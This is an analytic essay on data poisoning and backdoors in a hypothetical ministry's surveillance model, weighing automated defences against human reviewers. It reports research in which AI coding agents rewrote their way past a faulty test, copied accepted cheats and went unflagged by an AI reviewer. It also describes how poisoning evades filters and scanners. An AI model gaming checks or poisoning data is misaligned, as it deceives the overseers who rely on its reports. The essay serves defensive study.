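Certificates also weaken over repeated updates. Suppose the ministry retrains every week, keeps all its data, and has a certificate that covers one prediction against up to 120 poisoned examples. Four saboteurs each submit five poisoned examples a week. After six weeks the data contain 120, which the certificate still covers, but after seven weeks they contain 140 and the guarantee no longer applies.

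The result depends on what the ministry keeps and how much it accepts from each person. The certificate remains at 120 in the table, on the assumption that the winning answer's lead in the vote stays the same.

| Rule | Poisoned examples in the training data | When they exceed 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 more each week | Week 7 |
| Keep only the latest four weeks | At most 80 | Never |
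| Keep everything, accept two items per person per week | 8 more each week | Week 16 |
| Keep everything, accept ten items per person in total | At most 40 | Never |

A weekly cap only delays the problem, while a lifetime cap stops it until the saboteurs recruit others or obtain new identities. The four-week rule can withstand up to 30 poisoned examples a week, but it discards clean data, which could reduce the lead and so weaken the certificate.

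Discarding old data restores a certificate by removing old poisoned examples, since the certificate depends on how many are in the training data. It weakened Kloft and Laskov's filter, however, because that filter depends on an average that old clean data help to keep from shifting. A ministry that used both would have to choose which kind of attack it feared more, or keep old data for the filter and only recent data for the model.

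Deleting old data also works only if the ministry trains each new model from scratch. Many systems instead update the existing model, an approach called continual learning. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers a learner that has access only to its current dataset. Nobody can then filter the earlier data again, although the model may still retain what it learned from them.

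Continual learning systems often store some old examples and train on them repeatedly so that the model doesn't forget them. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) warns that any poison in this store is repeated too, so even a small amount might come to dominate. *BadGCL* (2026) studies networks of linked records, which a police force might use to map suspects' contacts. Its attacker can poison only an early period of training, and designs the backdoor to keep working after later clean updates.

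Outsiders can also poison a system through their feedback if it learns from users' reactions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user could permanently change a language model for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The user prompted the model until it produced an answer they wanted, then upvoted that answer. This taught models invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits. The user never wrote a training example, so a provenance check would correctly show that the text came from the developer's own model. The equivalent at the ministry would be an officer who confirms or rejects the model's flags.

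Researchers have begun developing certificates of robustness against attackers who adjust their poison as training proceeds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies one to ratings of how helpful chatbot answers are. The model it protects only adds up weighted features of each answer, so it is far simpler than the chatbots that such ratings help train.

### When the model labels its own training data

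The easiest way to get new labels is to use the model already in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that the previous model usually selects or labels some of the data for the next one, and that people correct only the mistakes they see. Someone who uses a spam filter notices junk in the inbox but seldom checks the spam folder for genuine messages. Likewise, the ministry seldom sees the mistakes its model makes when it clears people.

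Suppose saboteurs have planted 250 photographs that teach the model to treat anyone in a green scarf as a bystander. The following month, street cameras record 1,000 people in green scarves, 100 of whom are organisers. The model labels all 1,000 as bystanders, so officers investigate none of them, and the software files every photograph under that label. The next version learns from these 1,000 new examples, four times as many as the saboteurs planted. The 900 true labels strengthen the backdoor along with the 100 false ones, because they also teach the model to associate the scarf with bystanders.

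This undermines the four-week rule. By the time the ministry deletes the original 250 photographs, its own model has supplied poisoned replacements. The backdoor is also less likely to fade. Backdoors faded when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, but here the new data are not clean. A certificate would not reveal the problem if it counted only outsiders' submissions and treated the model's own labels as trustworthy.

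The ministry could instead train only on cases that officers had investigated, but then people in green scarves would disappear from the data, and nothing would correct the model's predictions about them. To break the loop, the ministry needs labels for people chosen independently of the model, for instance at random.

The loop can also harm innocent people. If false reports led the model to flag one neighbourhood, the police would watch it more closely and find more suspicious-looking activity there, even if its residents behaved like people elsewhere.

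### Honest change that looks like an attack

A real fashion for green scarves would produce the same footage as a staged one, and either could spread by 5% a month. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that a detector cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning. They had six months of real network traffic, but it changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They therefore tested gradual attacks on steadier, simulated traffic. Kloft and Laskov's limits also assume that the average of the clean data does not change.

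Any limit on change therefore involves a trade-off. If the ministry lets its model change by only 1% a month, a patient saboteur makes slow progress, but the model is also slow to learn a new habit that spreads through the population within weeks. A looser limit lets the model adapt faster, but also lets the saboteur alter it faster. The NSA's rule that gradual change is more likely to be drift would not have caught the 5% weekly increases.

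### A frozen test set

The simplest automatic release test uses a frozen test set, a fixed collection of examples with trusted labels. The software runs each new model on it and rejects any model that scores below a threshold. This catches general damage, such as the jump in error that Koh and colleagues caused in a spam filter, as well as failed training runs and corrupted files.

A narrow backdoor may not affect the score. If none of the ministry's 10,000 test photographs shows a green scarf, a model that ignores everyone in a green scarf can still score 100%. If ten of them show organisers in green scarves, the model loses at most 0.1 percentage points, which could easily fall within the normal variation between training runs.

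The test set also becomes outdated. Suppose the last reviewers assembled it in January, when most organisers arranged meetings in group chats, and by December they have moved elsewhere. A model that has learned the new method but become slightly worse at recognising the old one could score lower than its predecessor, and the software would then reject the better model. Passing the test in December would show only that a model could still find organisers who used the methods common in January.

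Someone has to label new examples to keep the test set current. If the ministry uses its own model for this and that model is poisoned, it will label organisers in green scarves as bystanders in the test set too, and the test will count the same mistake as correct when the next version makes it.

### Rejecting data that lower the score

A fixed set of known examples can also be used to test individual pieces of training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed a method for this called Reject On Negative Impact. They designed it for SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They first showed that a "dictionary attack" could make the filter useless. The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks genuine email. When such messages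 made up 1% of the training data, the filter labelled 36% of genuine email as spam or uncertain.

To test a new email, the defence:

1. draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from earlier messages;
2. trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one;
3. counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test emails;
4. repeats this five times, averages the results, and rejects the email if it does too much harm.

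Training on each dictionary email reduced the filter's correct decisions about genuine messages by at least 6.8 on average, while training on ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. The test was small, and it used a crude attack that damaged almost everything the filter did.

The defence could not distinguish ordinary spam from a second, narrower attack meant to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. This has little effect on how the filter classifies the test set, because the bid has not arrived yet and so is not in it. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. Similarly, the ministry's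 tests could catch photographs that help organisers hide only if the test set included the disguise they plan to use.

Even when the method works, it can make the filter worse at recognising genuine email. Huang and colleagues applied it to 1,000 training messages and report that the share of spam the filter recognised rose from 80% to 87%, but the share of genuine email it recognised fell from 98% to 95%.

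It would also be hard to apply to a large model. One email matters a lot to a filter trained on 20 others, but one photograph in a million would have almost no measurable effect. The ministry would have to test each item on a small stand-in model, which would take at least five million short training runs a month, and the stand-in might not learn the same things as the real one. Testing items one at a time would also miss poison that works only in combination with other data, such as the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used. If the test set was old, the software might reject honest posts about a new way of arranging meetings because they made the model worse at recognising the old one.

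### Comparing old and new versions

A single score can hide changes that cancel out, so the ministry could run the old and new models on the same 100,000 stored cases and list every answer that differed. Suppose 1,500 answers change, about half in each direction. The overall score might stay the same, but using software to group the changed cases could reveal that all 40 people in green scarves had gone from "organiser" to "bystander". Although an even mixture of changes looks like ordinary retraining, 40 changes in the same direction in one group would justify holding the release.

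This is probably the most useful automatic test against poison aimed at a particular group, because it doesn't need correct labels. But it needs stored cases that contain the trigger. If the organisers choose a sign that nobody has worn before, the two models will agree on every stored case and the test will miss the poison.

Slow poisoning can also pass if the software compares each version only with the one before it. A 5% weekly increase looks small each time but compounds to 63% in ten weeks. The ministry could also compare each new model with one from a year earlier, but the list of differences would then include a year of legitimate changes. A program could hold the release until the list became shorter, or let it through, but it could not find out the reason for a change, such as why people had started wearing scarves.

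### Scanning the model for backdoors

A backdoor scan examines the finished model and does not require the tester to know the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. The ministry would have access to the internals if it built its own model, but someone must still confirm that the data is clean. A few bad examples in the clean set greatly weakened one of the scanners that Zeng and colleagues tested.

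For each label, the well-known scanner Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model give that label to almost any input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner flags that change as a possible trigger. This works well for detecting a small patch that makes a model label any picture "aeroplane", but less well for the ministry's model, which has only two labels, "organiser" and "bystander", and so no group of normal labels to compare with.

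Scanners can also miss a trigger that is large, varies from picture to picture, or works only on certain people. They also raise false alarms, because models trained on clean data have natural shortcuts, like the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues found. An automatic system that rejected every model with a shortcut might never release a model. Questioning the model has similar limits, since the audits in *Phantom Transfer* barely separated poisoned models from clean ones.

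### Staged release and rollback

The ministry could first use a new model in one district while the old one continued to run everywhere else. Software would compare the number of people flagged in each area and expand the release only if nothing unusual happened. A trial like this catches problems that appear in ordinary use, such as a sudden rise in false alarms. It would not catch a backdoor whose trigger nobody used during the trial, and the organisers could wait to use the trigger until the model was running nationwide.

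If something goes wrong after release, a rollback returns the software to an earlier version. Kloft and Laskov describe an automatic rollback, in which the software restores a safe version and stops learning for a while if a filter's false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. In their tests the filter normally flagged 0.1% of harmless web requests, and they set the limit at 0.5%. They suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

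They could measure false alarms because they knew which requests were harmless. The ministry's software can count the people the model flags, but not how many are innocent unless someone investigates. A backdoor that hides organisers creates no false alarms. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an easier case. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that it was posting offensive messages in public and that the company shut it down after 16 hours.

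A rollback also requires a version known to be safe. After months of gradual poisoning, last month's model may be almost as bad as this month's, and no automatic test will have recorded when the poisoning began. Restoring a year-old model would remove more of the poison, but also a year of legitimate learning. The ministry would have to restore or clean the training data as well, or the next update would poison the model again.

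Saboteurs could also set off rollbacks on purpose. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send so much nonsense that the false alarms lead the operator to turn the system off. If false alarms made the ministry's software stop learning, its opponents could use the same method to keep an outdated model in service while they changed their habits.

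## What changes when the human reviewers are removed

An automatic test can hold back a suspicious model, but it cannot determine why people have started wearing green scarves. A human reviewer might find the reason, and reviewers do other jobs as well.

| Job | Possible replacement | What the ministry would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading items | Filters and language-model judges | Readers who catch most false labels |
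| Deciding which sources count as true | Signed sources, an old reference set, or examples that software picks | Someone who can notice that the standard is wrong or out of date |
| Recognising a new kind of attack | Alarms for unusual data, AI agents | The first description of the attack |
| Investigating incidents | Tracing programs, AI agents | Someone who can ask questions outside the database |
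| Changing the defence | Scheduled or AI-written updates | Changes that opponents cannot predict |
| Refusing to cooperate | None | A restraint on the rulers, and sometimes a warning |

Reading is the easiest of the reviewers' jobs to automate, because software can score all of the ministry's million monthly items and people miss most clean-label poison anyway. Recognising new attacks is harder to automate, and other defences depend on it. For example, the language-model judge in *Phantom Transfer* raised about a hundredth as many false alarms with a description of the attack as it did without one, but somebody has to write that description first.

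The ministry would be glad to end refusals, but it can learn from them. If an engineer refuses to train the model on a batch of arrests because most of the people arrested were bystanders, the engineer is also telling the ministry that its labels are false.

China's censors still use people for several of these jobs. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that software scans posts first and people make the final decision on ambiguous ones. Law also cites leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports. In those systems, analysts review the software's alerts, adjust its sensitivity and decide what to do next. These people look for forbidden posts and suspicious internet traffic, so their jobs don't show that a government needs people to detect poisoned data.

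### Defences that never change

Attackers can learn from their failures if a filter stays the same. Suppose 20 groups of saboteurs each try a different kind of poison, and each kind has a 10% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

All 20 groups could then use the successful kind the following month. If an engineer had changed the filter in the meantime, the groups might have to start again. Software could also switch at random between filters, but only ones that somebody had already designed.

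The saboteurs would also have to find out which kind of poison had worked. The ministry doesn't publish what its filter rejects, so without inside help they could only watch whom the police stopped, which depends on many other things. A disloyal employee could tell them, but a ministry without reviewers would have fewer employees who knew.

### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

The ministry could use several AI reviewers from different developers, so that one might catch what another missed. If two reviewers each miss a share p of the poison, the share that gets past both is:

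missed by both = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

The correlation between two reviewers' misses, r, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same items. If each reviewer misses 10% of the poison, together they miss 1% when r is 0 and 10% when r is 1.

Language models' errors seem far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the same correlations applied to missed poison, two AI reviewers would both miss 7.9% of it, while two equally accurate people would both miss 1.9% to 3.7%.

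Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The ministry might therefore do better to investigate any item that even one model flags, though it would then have to deal with false alarms from all 15.

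More capable models may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that are more accurate overall are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. None of these three studies tested models on poisoned data, where errors could be more or less correlated.

Human reviewers have shared blind spots too, such as clean-label poison, but they catch many false labels that outlier scores miss. Their main value may therefore be that they make different mistakes from the software.

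### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI reviewers that can see one another's decisions might also copy bad ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete, then measured how often they cheated anyway across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

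In the first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats in the record were labeled "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too.

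The reviewer's result is good evidence for automation, at least when misconduct is visible in the code. The copying is a problem for a ministry that relies on a group of AI reviewers, because if one got a difficult batch approved by skipping a check, others that read about it in a shared log might skip the check too.

But Vaid's agents were writing code, and they had an unusually strong reason to cheat because honest work could never pass the faulty test. Copying a visible cheat also differs from independently overlooking the same poison. The models did not learn from the experiment, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set would have lasting effects. Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid had no human comparison group but cites research in which people also broke rules more often after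 seeing others do so.

The ministry could stop the AI reviewers from seeing one another's decisions. It could also let them warn each other, but warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label and 82% copied one labelled as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid wrote that note for the experiment, but at the ministry someone outside the group of AI reviewers would have to discover the mistake.

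### Saboteurs among the reviewers

Human reviewers can poison data themselves. If 23 people read the ministry's million items, each reads about 43,000 a month. One disloyal reader could put false labels on 250 of those, or 0.6%. Zeng's annotators wrongly flagged about 9% of clean images, so a supervisor could easily mistake the sabotage for ordinary errors.

Some people in the AI industry want to sabotage its products. In January 2026, a group of insiders launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to add links that feed poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report that the anonymous person who publicised the campaign works for a major US technology company. The work of Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign.

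Poison Fountain is evidence that some insiders are willing to poison data, but not that they have succeeded. It works through the open web, so it is more likely to affect a general language model that the ministry builds on than the ministry's own surveillance data.

Removing human reviewers would close one route for insiders to poison the data but leave several others open. Labelling contractors could still submit false labels, and whoever maintains the filters or holds the signing keys could do more damage, with fewer colleagues to notice.

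The ministry could instead limit what reviewers can do. If they could set items aside but not add or relabel any, a disloyal reviewer could let poison through or reject good data, but could not create new poison. The ministry could also have a second person check each decision, as China's standard for generative AI does for annotations, so that a saboteur would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

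### Photographs altered to defeat facial recognition

Members of the public have already tried to poison facial recognition systems. Fawkes, a free program released in 2020, makes faint changes to people's photographs before they post them. A model trained on these photographs should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures. Users had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, came out in January 2021.

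*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. The tools worked against one standard model, which misidentified people 55% to 77% of the time if they had altered their pictures and 8% of the time if they had not.

The researchers then tried three defences:

1. They ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to recognise the altered and original versions as the same person. It then recognised users of the tools as well as it recognised anyone else.
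2. They trained a detector, which found 99.8% of the altered pictures. When it flagged a picture, it was right 99.8% of the time.
3. They switched to newer models that nobody had designed to resist the tools. Fawkes failed against a model published eight months after its release, and LowKey failed against one based on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI.

The defender has an advantage because it acts second. People must choose how to alter a photograph before they post it, and they can't change copies that someone else has already collected. The defender can keep those copies and train on them with any method invented later. Updating a photo-altering tool such as Fawkes doesn't restore the protection. A new version of Fawkes fooled one model every time, but the model's error rate was 6% when half of a person's pictures had been altered with the old version.

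Even one unaltered picture greatly weakened the protection, and a government usually has each person's ID photo. Poisoning is therefore a poor way to hide one's face from the state. This is the strongest evidence that the ministry could manage without reviewers, although the researchers used carefully prepared pictures and tested one user of the tools at a time.

However, the first two defences require someone to notice the tool, obtain it and change how the model is trained. An automatic retraining loop wouldn't do this unless someone had designed it to look for new tools. The third defence is easier to automate, because software could switch to a newer face model every year.

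The defender's advantage is also smaller when it needs to learn about behaviour. Faces change slowly, so a model can learn them from pictures taken before Fawkes existed, but old data about how organisers arrange meetings soon becomes useless. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that the advantage reverses when people disguise themselves in front of a camera, because the ministry has already chosen its model by then and people can adapt their disguises to it.

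Nightshade, a later tool from the lab that made Fawkes, lets artists change their pictures so that image generators learn to draw the wrong things. It has the same weakness as Fawkes, because a developer can keep the pictures until it has a way to clean them.

### How many people it takes

Governments and their allies can produce poisoned data on a scale that dissidents can't, so dissidents would have to rely on coordination instead of volume. DFRLab found 37 articles from the Pravda network in the Common Crawl archive in November 2024, and about 40,000 items in English a year later.

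In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups of people who agree to change their own data to influence a company's algorithm. They trained language models more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. They conclude that a group can have significant control even if it is an "exceedingly small" fraction of the users.

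A small group can succeed because it doesn't have to outnumber everyone else. Suppose a model simply learns which label most often goes with a green scarf, and the ministry already has 50 photographs of scarf-wearers, all labelled "organiser". To change the model's answer, a group needs to outnumber those 50 photographs and can ignore the rest of the million items. If each member supplies one photograph, and a share s of these get the label "bystander" while the rest get "organiser", the number of members, n, must satisfy:

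n > 50 ÷ (2s − 1)

If every photograph gets the label the group wants, 51 people are enough. If 80% do, the group needs 84 people, and if 60% do, it needs 251. If half or fewer do, the plan fails no matter how many people join. Real models are more complex, but the example shows why control over labels matters as much as the size of the group.

*Sync or Sink* (2025) also found that errors in carrying out a plan weaken collective action, especially when they affect labels. Organisers may sometimes do better by coordinating a small group well than by recruiting more people. Real movements are often split into several groups with different strategies, as Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. If each group picked its own disguise, each would have to reach the threshold separately.

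Freelancers can recruit openly, but protesters would have to tell every participant about the scarf, and any of them might be an informant. If an informant reported the plan, an engineer could find the photographs and remove them. Without engineers, an officer would need some way to give the description to an automated judge, or the model could keep learning from the photographs even after the police knew about the sabotage.

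### Data distorted by fear

The ministry's data would be misleading even if nobody tried to poison it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared a model trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with one trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two models associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and collective action.

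In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls the wider problem the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government represses people, the less they reveal and the less its AI can learn from them. Yang found that automated censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially in a political crisis, when the government needs it most.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a censorship model from a Chinese social media company. Training on more censored posts made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

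Law is less optimistic about foreign data, because people in China use slang and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. Foreign posts would also give the ministry's exiled opponents an easy way to poison its data. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples of coded language there. A filter can't counter this tactic, because it withholds useful data without adding anything false to remove.

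Reviewers who know the local slang could help interpret the remaining data. But they and other officials may be afraid to report the truth. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A provenance check would have accepted those false records because they came from officials with the authority to set the codes.

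In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make rulers' misconceptions worse. Farrell later explained that biased systems can reinforce their own errors anywhere, but authoritarian states have fewer open critics to correct them. He described the essay's arguments as plausible rather than established. A human reviewer could be one of those critics, but may add little to what software can do if too frightened to contradict the data.

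### AI agents as investigators

AI agents could do some of the investigating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original tests. The new tests include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

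Many of the tasks in an investigation have similarly checkable answers. An agent could trace a wrong prediction to the training examples behind it, look up who supplied them and search for similar ones. It could then retrain the model without those examples and check whether the mistake disappeared.

Agents are weaker when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Inventing a test for an unknown backdoor is probably more like designing an evaluation than solving a programming problem. But METR chose these tasks to study AI research, and the weakness may not last because models are improving rapidly.

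Some questions also require information that isn't in any database. An agent could search the web to find out whether green scarves belong to a football club, but saboteurs could have made a website for a club that doesn't exist, so someone might have to go to a match to check.

An agent that could repair the system would need permission to delete data and change filters, so one of its mistakes could do as much damage as the sabotage. The agent would also read posts by the people it was investigating, who might write some of them to mislead it.

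### A few trusted experts

The ministry could keep five engineers instead of dismissing everyone or employing 23 readers. Software would do most of the reading, and one engineer could check what it flagged while the others investigated leads, updated the reference sets and changed the filters. SAGE needs only 22 verified images in its standard test, which suggests that a little expert work can achieve a lot once someone has found examples of the poison.

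A smaller team is also less likely to include a saboteur. If each employee independently has a 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 37% for 23 people and 10% for five. But each of the five would have much more control over the system than a reader, so the ministry would need at least two of them to approve every change.

Finding five people who are both loyal and competent may be hard. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a theory in which repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then values loyalty over competence and makes more bad decisions. A ministry that chose its experts mainly for loyalty might get people who couldn't recognise an attack or wouldn't admit that the model was wrong.

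Competent experts would also keep the power to refuse, which the ministry wanted to eliminate. If all five stopped work, the defences would stay as they were until the ministry found replacements, who would need months to learn the system.

The most direct test of what the experts add would be to run the same enforcement system with and without them while a team of testers tries to poison both. The experiments with annotators, altered photographs and AI agents each tested only one part of such a system, so they can't show how many attacks five experts would stop that software alone would miss.
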